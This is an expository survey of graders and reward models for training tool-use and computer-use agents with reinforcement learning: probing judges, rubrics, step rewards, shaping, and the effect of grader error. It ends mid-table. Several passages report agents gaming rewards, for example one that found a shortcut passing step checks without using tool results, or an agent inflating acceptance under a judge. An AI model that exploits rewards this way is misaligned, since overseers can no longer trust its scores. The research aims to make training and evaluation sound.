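The agent's text slightly helped the judge evaluate the stronger agent but made it worse at evaluating the weaker one, whose reasoning contained more false statements. VAGEN's summary keeps the agent's observations and actions but removes its plans and analysis. For the invoice job, such a summary would record which email the agent opened and which cell it edited, but not why it attributed the $300 difference to a discount.

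Probing adds a lot of work. VAGEN took an average of 17.4 steps to check an attempt by the stronger agent, compared with a single pass for an ordinary judge. Without the tools for acting in the environment, it took 6.4 steps, but its agreement with the test scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%. It still needed fewer screenshots than ZeroGUI, since it could choose which ones to open. The environment also has to stay available until the check ends, and a careless grader can change it, for example by opening an email, which may mark it as read. When Cui and colleagues had VAGEN check the same attempt several times, they restricted it to actions that only read information.

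Unlike most of this work, their study tests reward models by training an agent with them. They used GRPO to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the weaker agent in the table, on about 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks, with 16 attempts at each. The agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN as the reward model and to 30.5% with ProRe. If training used each task once, VAGEN checked about 96,000 attempts, taking nearly 1.5 million steps at about 15 steps per check.

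That is good evidence that better verdicts can produce a better agent, particularly because test scripts, not VAGEN itself, measured the final success rate. But a script can only measure success on tasks with a definite end state. No one has tested whether training with a probing grader would also help an agent write useful memos.

A newer system, *VeriCUA* (2026), can decline to give a verdict. On OSWorld it decided 78% of cases and was right on 88.7% of those. When undecided attempts are counted as failures, its overall accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 73.4% for an ordinary judge that reads screenshots. It accepted 13.9% of failed attempts as successes, compared with 27.9% for the ordinary judge.

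### Investigating before the agent starts

Probing can take less work if one investigation serves every attempt at a task. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method for software repairs. A capable agent reads the bug report, explores the code and writes a weighted rubric for fixing that bug. The criteria cover whether a repair changes the right files, meets the request, avoids shortcuts such as disabling tests, and is likely to run. A second model then uses the rubric to score each proposed repair without running it.

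Shao and colleagues used web searches in a similar way for DR Tulu's initial criteria. For the invoice job, an agent could search the inbox in advance and list the credit notes that the memo should mention.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the rubrics on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Two models each attempted every problem 16 times, and the rubric scores determined which attempt to submit. The submitted repairs solved 54.2% of the problems for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B and 40.6% for Qwen3-32B. Both results were at least 3.5 percentage points higher than those of the strongest alternative method. When the model that wrote the rubrics had the bug report but no access to the code, the results fell by 1.4 and 4.0 points respectively.

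The rubric scores also had a ROC-AUC of 0.886 against the benchmark's tests, so a randomly chosen repair that passed had an 88.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one that failed. That chance would be 50% if the scores were unrelated to the test results.

The tests are an imperfect standard. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Tests can also be too lenient. Raghavendra and colleagues examined repairs that passed the tests but scored poorly on the rubric. In 54% of these cases, the low score reflected a substantive problem, such as a repair that hid the symptom and left the cause in place. In the other 46%, the rubric's criticisms were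 of little use, for instance because it required one particular way to fix the bug.

All of these results concern choosing among finished attempts, which requires less of a grader than training does. To choose one of 16 repairs, a grader only has to score a good one highest. GRPO uses all 16 scores, so mistakes in scoring the other 15 also affect what the agent learns.

Ties matter more in training for the same reason. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports that ordinary judges gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its grader averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each, which makes ties much rarer. With these finer scores, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 73.1% to 77.5%. The paper also reports using the scores as rewards, but only for robots and written mathematics.

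### Testing the grader before using it

Developers usually test a grader by checking that it gives a correct answer full marks. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows that a grader can pass this test and still give high marks to a seriously flawed document. Coding models wrote 603 checking programs for office tasks, and all of them gave their reference answers full marks. For 38 tasks, the researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document. None of the 38 programs failed the corrupted version. Twenty-five still gave it full marks, and the other 13 detected the error but lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because they averaged that item with many others. Shi and colleagues recommend failing the whole document when such a number is wrong.

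The judge gave a financial memo known to be perfect only 0.5 because the software that prepared its input had left out the charts. Yet it marked the items about the charts as correct while stating that it couldn't verify them. After a vision model processed the charts, the memo scored 0.98.

In another test, the judge gave 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175 to three identical copies of one output. If these were the rewards for a GRPO group, the advantages would be −1.36, +0.34 and +1.02, so training would discourage one attempt and reinforce the other two for the same result. Shi and colleagues therefore use programs for items that need a reproducible verdict and keep the judge for subjective ones. They work at Scale AI and tested the company's own training data and graders, so these failures may be larger or smaller with other developers' graders. Another developer could easily repeat the corruption test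 by changing $300 to $3,000 in a good invoice memo and seeing how far the score falls.

Graders can also be too strict. In a customer-service task from *VerifierBench* (2026), a model wrote a checker with a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless query that the task allowed, so the checker would reject a correct attempt that used it. *Veritas* (2026) addresses a different cause of bad verdicts. A coding agent that writes a checker can explore the whole environment and may assume that the checker will have access to it too, when the checker will receive only certain files. Veritas therefore begins by giving the agent a list of the evidence the checker will receive.

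Reward Engine, the system for office tasks from Feng and colleagues, tests its checks more systematically. For each task, it creates examples that should pass, examples with a deliberate error, and near misses. Language models label these without seeing the grader's verdicts. When a check's result differs from the label, the system drafts a repair and accepts it only if it resolves at least one disagreement and doesn't break any case the grader already got right. The grader then doesn't change while the agent revises its work.

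Each check also returns the evidence for its verdict, such as the figures it expected and found. The verdict distinguishes between an actual error, missing evidence, and a check that failed to run. In the invoice job, this would prevent an unreadable spreadsheet from counting as a bad memo.

The labels are the main weakness, because Feng and colleagues did not measure their accuracy and the repair rule protects right and wrong labels equally. On two benchmarks of office and tool-use tasks, the finished graders did not reverse the benchmark's ordering on 82.3% and 80.5% of pairs of attempts, although they may have seen some of those attempts during construction. Using the graders to select an attempt achieved 26% and 39% of the possible gain over choosing at random. The graders were not tested in reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether they would stay accurate for an agent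 training against them.

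## Which steps of a long attempt should be rewarded?

Even a correct verdict on a whole attempt doesn't show which step caused the result. Suppose the agent makes 40 tool calls on the invoice job. In 39 of them it searches for the right invoices, opens the right emails and notes the right figures, but in the other it overwrites a figure in the spreadsheet, and the grader fails the attempt. With a single outcome reward, GRPO gives all 40 calls the same negative advantage, so training discourages the 39 sound calls as strongly as the one that ruined the job. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem.

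When all the calls in an attempt share one score, averaging over many attempts corrects some of the errors in credit. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so if every attempt begins with the same search, the updates that encourage and discourage that search roughly cancel out. But a good call that happens to occur only in failed attempts is still penalized. Training needs many more attempts to separate such coincidences from real mistakes, and the number grows with the length of the task because more calls share each score.

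Agents also fail more often at long tasks. If each call has a 90% chance of being sound and one bad call ruins the job, the agent succeeds at a 5-call task 59% of the time but at a 40-call task only 1.5% of the time. If it attempts the longer task 16 times, all 16 attempts fail about 79% of the time, and with a pass-or-fail reward the agent then learns nothing from the 640 tool calls it made.

### Three ways to credit a step

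One remedy is a process reward for correctness. A judge reads each step and decides whether it was correct, for example whether the agent opened an email from the right supplier. The judge can do this even when every attempt fails. But a correct step may achieve nothing. If each reading of a relevant email earns a reward, the agent can collect five rewards by reading the same email five times.

A process reward can instead measure progress, which is how much a step changes the chance of success. To estimate this, developers can save the environment just before the step, let the agent finish the job ten times from there, and do the same from just after the step. If five of the first ten continuations succeed and eight of the second ten do, the step gets a reward of 0.3. Rereading an email would get a reward near zero. But running ten continuations from each of the 40 points where the agent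 chooses a call takes 400 extra runs to score a single attempt, and the 0.3 still has a standard error of about 0.2. The estimate also depends on the agent, because finding an email that explains the $300 difference raises the chance of success only if the agent can understand the explanation.

AgentPRM, from Choudhury's *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), was an early use of progress estimates for language-model agents. The agent attempted tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and a process reward model learned to predict the average final result after each action. The agent then trained against that model, and the cycle repeated. Models with 3 billion parameters trained this way beat prompted GPT-4o. But ALFWorld checks success exactly, so the process reward model always had reliable results to learn from.

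The third remedy is a value function, which is trained on finished attempts to predict the reward and needs no extra continuations. If its prediction drops from 0.55 to 0.35 after a tool call that overwrites a figure, that call gets a negative advantage even if earlier calls in the same attempt get positive ones.

AgentPRM shows that a process reward and a value function can be nearly the same model, used differently in training. A process reward gives the agent something new to maximize, while a value function predicts the existing reward. If the value function is used only as a baseline, its errors make the updates noisier but don't change which behavior they favor on average. Errors in a process reward, however, can teach the agent to do the wrong thing.

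### Adding rewards without changing the goal

Potential-based shaping is a way to add step rewards without that danger. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, its ordinary reward r becomes

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

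Suppose the invoice job takes three steps, γ is 1, and the starting state has a potential of 0.3:

| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the invoice that a supplier billed twice | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Finds the missing credit note | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Sends the memo, which ends the job | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

The added rewards sum to (0.5 − 0.3) + (0.8 − 0.5) + (0 − 0.8) = −0.3. Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to the last potential minus the first. With a smaller γ, the discounted terms telescope in the same way, to γ³Φ(end) − Φ(start).

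A memo that earns 1 therefore brings a total of 0.7, and a memo that earns 0 brings −0.3, so the difference is still 1. Every route from the same start loses the same 0.3, so the best policy stays the best. An agent also can't gain extra reward by undoing a step and repeating it, because undoing the step subtracts the reward it got for taking it.

This guarantee holds under three conditions. The potential must depend only on the state, which must include any of the agent's history that the potential uses. The added terms must use the same γ as the total the agent maximizes. The potential must also be zero wherever an attempt ends, including when a step limit cuts it off. If the finished job above kept a potential of 0.8, the agent would gain 0.5 from shaping even if the memo was worthless, and it might do better by stopping at a promising moment than by finishing properly. When the conditions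 hold, even a badly chosen Φ leaves the best policy unchanged, though it can make that policy slower to find.

In GRPO, the added terms cancel out if a developer sums them into one outcome reward, because they come to the same constant for every attempt at a task. Shaping helps only if the algorithm credits each step with the rewards that come after it. With γ at 1, those rewards sum to the rest of the ordinary reward minus Φ of the state where the agent took the step. The algorithm would compute the same quantity if it used Φ as its baseline, so a good value function is also a good potential.

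### Rewarding what successful attempts did

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, describe a process reward that a developer can build from nothing but past results. It favors actions that were more common in successful attempts than in failed ones:

reward = outcome + λ × clip(log(w⁺ / w⁻))

Here w⁺ is how often, in successful attempts, the agent took this action in this state at this point of the attempt, and w⁻ is the same frequency in failed attempts. The clip keeps the logarithm within a fixed range, and λ sets its weight. If w⁺ is 30% and w⁻ is 10%, the action gets log 3, or about 1.1, before weighting. A robot almost never sees exactly the same camera image twice, so Tsao and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones and calculate the ratio from its output. They keep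 updating the classifier with new attempts.

This bonus depends on the action as well as the state and isn't a difference of potentials, so the telescoping argument doesn't cover it. Tsao and colleagues instead prove that any policy that maximizes the new reward also maximizes the original one. They assume that the outcome is success or failure and that the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Under these assumptions, if an action once led to success, the agent can return to that state, repeat the action and succeed again. When effects vary, a past success may have been due to luck. An agent that skips a supplier's emails might succeed because the simulated supplier happened to write again with the correct figure, and the bonus would encourage it to skip them next time.

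Measuring progress with continuations from the middle of an attempt requires restoring the environment exactly as it was at that point. Developers can often do this for a spreadsheet and inbox by saving a copy, but not for a cloth that a robot has half folded over a knife. Success visitation matching doesn't require restoring the environment mid-attempt because it uses only complete attempts from ordinary starting points.

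The experiments were all in robotics. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, policies trained with the new reward reached success rates above 80%, generally faster than with other rewards. On three harder tasks, policies trained with the new reward succeeded about 90% of the time, while the other rewards produced no improvement. In tests with a real robot arm, a person marked each attempt as a success or failure. The arm's success rate passed 80% on all three tasks, including two on which training with the outcome reward alone made no progress. Tsao and colleagues also fine-tuned a general robot model that initially succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. With the bonus, it reached 90% in about half as many steps as without it.

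They suggest language models as a direction for future work. Invoice attempts would be harder because good memos differ in quality, and a pass-or-fail outcome scores them all the same. The method also needs some successes to learn from, as does a value function trained on outcomes. If all 16 attempts and every earlier one failed, neither can show which failure came closest to success. A judge can, if it can recognize good work without having seen the agent produce any.

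### SeekJudge and the shortage of mistakes

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, tested such a judge on computer-use agents. SeekJudge first turns the attempt into a text timeline. It then asks questions about individual screenshots until it has enough evidence, scores the whole attempt, and puts each step into one of nine classes. Completing a sub-goal is worth 0.15 and reversing an earlier mistake 0.05. A detour costs 0.05, and a wrong action that affects the result costs 0.15. The reward is

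reward = score for the whole attempt + 2 × average step score

GRPO still gives every step of the attempt the same advantage. The step scores only help to rank attempts against each other, and one mistake hardly changes an attempt's reward. If an attempt has 39 neutral steps and one wrong action, the average step score is −0.15/40, which lowers the reward by 0.0075. The score for the whole attempt therefore has to reflect the damage. The step scores are averaged because a sum would let an agent get a higher reward just by taking more steps.

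To measure how well judges assess steps, Wan and colleagues built CUAStepBench, which has 278 attempts in 177 applications. People labeled all 5,634 steps as correct or not, and only about 500 were errors. A judge that called every step correct would be right about 91% of the time and useless for finding mistakes. Wan and colleagues therefore use F1, which combines the share of flagged steps that really are errors (precision) with the share of errors that the judge flags (recall):

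| Judge | Precision, error steps | Recall, error steps | F1, error steps | F1, whole attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge, 9 billion parameters | 44.5 | 33.1 | 38.0 | 74.2 |
| SeekJudge with larger models | 48.7 | 43.0 | 45.7 | 74.9 |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 49.5 | 30.6 | 37.9 | 68.5 |
| Human expert | — | — | — | 82.2 |

The small SeekJudge misses two thirds of the errors, and more than half of the steps it flags are fine. Wan and colleagues made the benchmark hard on purpose by keeping attempts whose outcome their own system couldn't judge with confidence. The human score comes from one expert who judged whole attempts without seeing the labels. There is no human score for individual steps, so it's hard to say how much of the judges' poor performance comes from steps that people would also dispute.

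Despite these errors, SeekJudge worked well as a reward. Wan and colleagues trained two agents separately on three groups of OSWorld tasks and measured success on other tasks with OSWorld's own checking programs. Agents trained with SeekJudge's reward had success rates averaging 3.3 percentage points higher than agents trained with rewards from the checking programs, with a standard error of 1.15. The agents trained with the programs' rewards did better on the training tasks. Each group had at most 24 of these tasks, so SeekJudge's advantage may come partly from its agents adapting less closely to a few tasks.

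For one agent on presentation tasks, they also compared versions of the reward:

| Reward | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| Checking program | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, graded score for the whole attempt | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, graded score plus average step score | 38.8% |

The step scores appear to add 5.2 points, but a single comparison like this has a standard error of about 2.8 points, judging by the variation between repeated runs. Wan and colleagues also tried giving each step its own advantage, based on its own score. Across the six combinations of agent and task group, the change in test success ranged from a loss of 10.0 points to a gain of 10.3. One agent lost 3.4 points on average and the other stayed about level. This isn't surprising if SeekJudge mislabels as many steps in training as it does on the benchmark, because a separate advantage applies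 each mistake directly to a step instead of averaging it with other scores.

### Useful detours and cheap points

Some steps look wrong but later turn out to be useful. The agent may open an email from the wrong supplier and find a forwarded credit note. A judge that sees the attempt only up to the point where the agent opens the email would probably penalize that step. SeekJudge reads the whole timeline before it classifies anything, and CUAStepBench counts a detour as correct unless it harms the result. But SeekJudge's training reward deducts 0.05 for a detour, which could discourage the agent from exploring. A progress estimate handles this case better, because the chance of success rises once the agent finds the credit note.

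A more serious objection is that every extra reward gives the agent something else to exploit. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) compares seven rewards for agents that answer questions by looking up facts in a structured database. One reward used a program to check four features of the agent's steps, and the agent found a shortcut that passed the checks without using what the tools returned. In the invoice job, an agent rewarded for each email search could run many searches and ignore the results.

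Potential-based shaping prevents an agent from gaining reward through loops of this kind, but neither SeekJudge's step scores nor that four-part reward is potential-based. SeekJudge still resisted exploitation fairly well. While one agent trained on it, the share of attempts that SeekJudge accepted rose by 13.7 percentage points, and the share that the checking programs accepted rose by 9.5. With CUAJudge, which gives only a pass or fail for the whole attempt, the rises were 30.1 and 5.1 points. So a reward without step scores can be easier to exploit than one with them, although the two judges differ in too many ways to show what the step scores contributed.

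### Why many methods leave out value functions

Value functions are the oldest of the three remedies, but GRPO doesn't use one, and daily.dev's summary of a conversation with OpenAI co-founder John Schulman describes them as currently unpopular in reinforcement learning. One reason is the extra computation a second large network requires. Patel raised another in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, his November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, also a co-founder of OpenAI. He cited an argument from DeepSeek's R1 paper that there are so many possible partial attempts that a model may struggle to learn what each is worth. A programmer can also have a wrong idea, go back and still solve the problem, so a partial attempt that looks bad may be worth a lot.

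Sutskever thought this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". He compared the problem to chess, where a player who loses a piece can learn from the mistake before the game ends. Similarly, an agent that spends a thousand steps on an approach and finds it unpromising could get a signal about the decision to try it, long before it has a solution to grade. He expected value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but he also said that anything they can do is possible without them, "just more slowly".

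That concession matters less for short answers than for long attempts. When an answer takes a few seconds to generate, a developer can make up for noisy credit assignment by sampling more answers. An attempt with forty tool calls in a simulated office takes much longer, so if learning is slow, the training run may end before the agent has learned the job. But Sutskever gave no experimental results, and the robot experiments tested a different method, so it remains open whether value functions would be worth using to train office agents.

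### When tool use collapses

An agent's score can fall to zero for reasons that have little to do with which of its steps were good. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with GRPO on 300 tool-use questions. The model received a positive reward only if it completed the whole interaction. Its score on the test questions fell from 3.5% to 0%. By then, it typically output only the marker that opens a tool call and the marker that ends the agent's turn, with no call in between.

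Hao and colleagues then tested the collapsed model on unfamiliar tools. It scored 0 in the call format used in training, compared with 31.6 for the untrained model. It scored 24.75 in a different format, close to the untrained model's 26.0. The model could still choose and call tools, but training had broken its ability to do so in the original format. This evidence covers only single calls, since both models scored 0 on multi-turn tasks in the new format.

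Alternating reinforcement learning with imitation of correct solutions prevented the collapse. The best version also trained the model on written comments about the strengths and weaknesses of its steps, and raised its test score from 3.5% to 25.75%. For a second small model, adding the comments gave a lower score than imitating correct solutions alone. But the first model's score in the unfamiliar call format fell from 26.0 to 12.0, so the imitation had made its skill depend more on one way of writing calls.

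Step rewards don't necessarily prevent this kind of failure. In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, an agent rewarded for using a variety of tools answered 32.2% of questions correctly after 100 training steps. It then began putting its searches inside the part of its output reserved for reasoning. By step 200 the software could no longer read the agent's calls, and by step 250 the agent's score was close to zero.

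Sometimes, though, an agent stops using tools because it does better without them. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) trained an agent to answer questions about images, with an optional tool for locating objects. Its tool use fell from about 20% early in training to about 2%, while its accuracy rose to 59.2%. A chart of tool calls alone would look much the same in both cases. To help tell the two cases apart before blaming the reward, a developer could log how many calls the software can read and retest a failed agent in another call format.

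## How accurate must the reward model be?

SeekJudge missed two thirds of the wrong steps on its benchmark, yet agents that trained on its rewards improved. Agents can learn from a grader that is often wrong because training averages over many attempts, and random errors tend to cancel out. How much error training can tolerate depends on which attempts the grader gets wrong.

### The simplest case

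Suppose every attempt at the invoice job is either good or bad, and the grader gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Let p be the agent's success rate. The grader accepts a bad attempt with probability α (the false-positive rate) and rejects a good one with probability β (the false-negative rate). A good attempt then earns 1 − β on average and a bad one earns α, so the agent's expected reward is

p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α = α + (1 − α − β)p

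If the agent can't influence α or β, it can raise its reward only by changing p. The effect of changing p depends on 1 − α − β, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J. If J is positive, succeeding more often brings more reward, so training pushes the agent toward success on average. If J is zero, the reward is the same whatever the agent does, so training can't teach it to succeed. If J is negative, the agent gets more reward by failing. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, J is 0.5, so each extra success adds half as much reward as it would with a perfect grader.

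By this calculation, any grader that does better than chance is accurate enough, provided its chance of error depends only on whether the attempt was good or bad. If the judge accepts every bad memo that mentions an early-payment discount and rejects all other bad memos, the agent can raise α by mentioning discounts, and the calculation no longer holds.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in a large group the average advantage of a good attempt then exceeds that of a bad one by

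J / σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q = α + Jp

Here q is the share of attempts the grader accepts. Since σ is positive, dividing by it changes the size of the gap but not its sign.

### When successes are rare

Agents often start with low success rates on long tasks, which makes false positives more harmful. Suppose α and β are both 0.1. If the agent succeeds half the time, then out of 100 attempts the grader accepts 45 successes and 5 failures, so one in ten accepted attempts is a failure. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, the grader accepts 9 successes and 9 failures, so half of the accepted attempts are failures.

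| Success rate | Failures among accepted attempts | Advantage gap, perfect grader | Advantage gap, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 50% | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 92% | 10.1 | 2.6 |

J is 0.8 in every row, so the average update always points in the right direction. The imperfect grader keeps 80% of the gap that a perfect one would give when the success rate is 50%, but only about a quarter of it when the success rate is 1%.

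Reducing false negatives doesn't help much here. At a 10% success rate, cutting the false-negative rate β from 0.1 to 0.01 only lowers the share of failures among accepted attempts from 50% to 48%. Cutting the false-positive rate α to 0.01 instead lowers it to 9%. To get back to one failure in ten accepted attempts, as on the easier task, the developer needs an α of about 0.011, a ninth of its earlier value.

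Suppose a group consists of 16 attempts at the same task, and all of them fail. A perfect grader gives them the same reward, so the agent learns nothing. A grader with a 10% false-positive rate accepts at least one of them 81% of the time. If it accepts exactly one, that attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each, so training strongly reinforces a failure. These random errors average out over many groups, but they add a lot of noise to the rare groups that contain a real success.

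Real judges can be much worse than this example. On *OSReward*'s hard attempts, the best judge accepted about 30% of failures and rejected about 30% of successes, which gives a J of 0.4. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time, 79% of the attempts that a judge with those error rates accepts would be failures.

### Experiments with deliberate errors

Most experiments on grader errors use mathematics or code, where a program can grade answers almost exactly. Researchers can then corrupt a known share of the rewards and measure the damage. Almost all of these experiments train models to give single written answers, not to use tools over many steps.

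Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem in each group. They ran each program against tests, then flipped some verdicts at random before passing them to GRPO. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first try. The table gives the averages of five runs, each lasting 1,410 steps:

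| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

As the formula predicts, whether the model improved depended on the sign of J. The model still learned something when the grader rejected 70% of correct programs, but it lost its ability to solve the problems when the grader was slightly worse than chance.

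The two graders with a J of 0.3 show that false positives do more harm than false negatives. One explanation is the standard deviation, σ. When the model solves 13% of problems, a grader that wrongly rejects 70% of good programs accepts very few programs, so σ is small and the advantage gap is about 1.6. The gap is about 0.7 for a grader that wrongly accepts 70% of bad programs. In groups of eight attempts, the difference between the graders is smaller but in the same direction.

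Rad and colleagues also predict that random errors slow learning without changing the final policy. With a J of 0.5, training would take roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point. Their runs were too short to test this. The prediction also leaves out the KL penalty, which many developers use to keep the policy close to its starting point. With this penalty, training settles where any further gain in reward would be offset by a larger penalty. Random errors shrink the gains in reward but not the penalty, so the final policy is worse however long training lasts.

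### Errors that hit a whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested larger models on short Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, with a small penalty for leaving out the code block. In the main experiment, they sometimes reversed all the test results for a whole group of attempts.

Qwen3-8B scored 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training on correct rewards. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards in up to 20% of groups, the average score stayed within 1 point of 0.890. It was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 lower at 30%, then dropped substantially from 40% on. But the validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the results don't establish that 20% noise is harmless.

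Other kinds of error did more damage at the same rate. With 10% noise, reversing whole groups left Qwen3-8B with a final score of 0.883, compared with 0.884 for clean training at the same step. Reversing individual attempts gave 0.863, and reversing individual test results gave 0.852. These last two figures come from only two runs each, but there is a mathematical reason to expect some difference. Reversing a whole group changes only the sign of every advantage, so at a 10% rate the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the correct one. Reversing one attempt changes the group's mean and standard deviation, so the other attempts get the wrong advantages too.

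A judge can also accept or reject every attempt in a group, for example failing every memo because it can't open the spreadsheet. Suppose it has a 10% chance of misgrading all the good attempts in a group and, independently, a 10% chance of misgrading all the bad ones. Plesner and colleagues' formula implies that the advantages are correct in 81% of groups, zero in 18% and reversed in 1%. The average is again 0.8 times the correct advantage, but the advantages are reversed in 1% of groups instead of 10%. Two graders with the same error rates can therefore give quite different learning signals.

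Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a peak score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 for training with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the correct results, so a low false-negative rate isn't enough to ensure good training. The smaller judge accepted more wrong results, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of false positives, because there was only one run per judge and the judges differed in several ways.

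### When the answer key is wrong

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that a model trained entirely on supposedly wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked those wrong answers and found that many were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. For others, the checking program failed to recognize the correct answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang rechecked the answers with GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5, reviewed a sample by hand, and removed 16.4% of the data.

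They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, than the same model trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Smaller amounts of noise did less harm, with a drop of 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong.

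Human errors in training data also make models less accurate. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for training models to translate questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original version than when trained on the corrected one.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, attributes the apparent conflict with Plesner and colleagues' results to a difference in the kind of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model encountered a problem, so a mistake in one round did not tend to recur in the next. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself and stayed the same throughout training, so training consistently rewarded the model for mistakes it was already inclined to make.

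The error formula gives the same result if J is calculated separately for each question. If a question's answer key is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer, so β is 1 and J is −α, which is negative whenever some of the model's wrong answers match the key. A dataset can have a high average J even if 10% of its questions train the model toward the wrong answer. A rubric for the invoice job that gave the wrong reason for the $300 difference would have this effect, because it would penalize the correct explanation in every attempt.

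Even random errors can do more harm than J suggests. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped. In another study in their synthesis, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Some of the computer-use judges measured earlier fall between those two figures. These results show that inaccurate judges can do harm, but they don't establish a threshold for agents, because the effect of a given accuracy depends on the success rate and the kinds of error.

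Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi found none that studied verifier errors in agent training. The comparison by Cui and colleagues comes close. Their agent improved more with VAGEN than with the less accurate ProRe, but they didn't vary the error rates in a controlled way.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the grader is wrong, she can adjust the training signal. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces each reward r with

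(r − α) / (1 − α − β)

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, an accepted attempt gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A good attempt then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a bad one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, which are the rewards a perfect grader would give. But the formula divides by J, so when J is close to zero, a single error can produce a huge reward.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, β. It gives a rejected attempt a weight of β − 1 and an accepted one a weight of β, or −0.8 and +0.2 in this example. On average, good attempts get a weight of 0 and bad ones get −0.7. Training therefore lowers the probability of bad attempts, which leaves more for good ones.

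Neither correction works if the developer applies it to the rewards before GRPO normalizes them. The backward correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and normalization cancels both changes. Normalization also cancels the forward weights, because any two different numbers for accepted and rejected attempts give the same normalized advantages. Cai and colleagues therefore insert their corrected values after normalization, in place of the usual advantages.

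One way to estimate the false-negative rate during training is to have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 60 answers and rejects 40. If the language model rechecks 10 of the rejected answers and finds 2 correct, then about 8 of the 40 were probably correct. The estimated false-negative rate is therefore 8 out of 68 correct answers, or about 12%. This assumes that every accepted answer is correct, which is reasonable for a strict mathematics checker but not for a lenient judge of office work.

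Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction with this estimate on four small models. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, it beat training on the uncorrected checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Replacing the checker with the small language model as a judge made the results worse for all four:

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with forward correction |
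|---|---|---|---|---|
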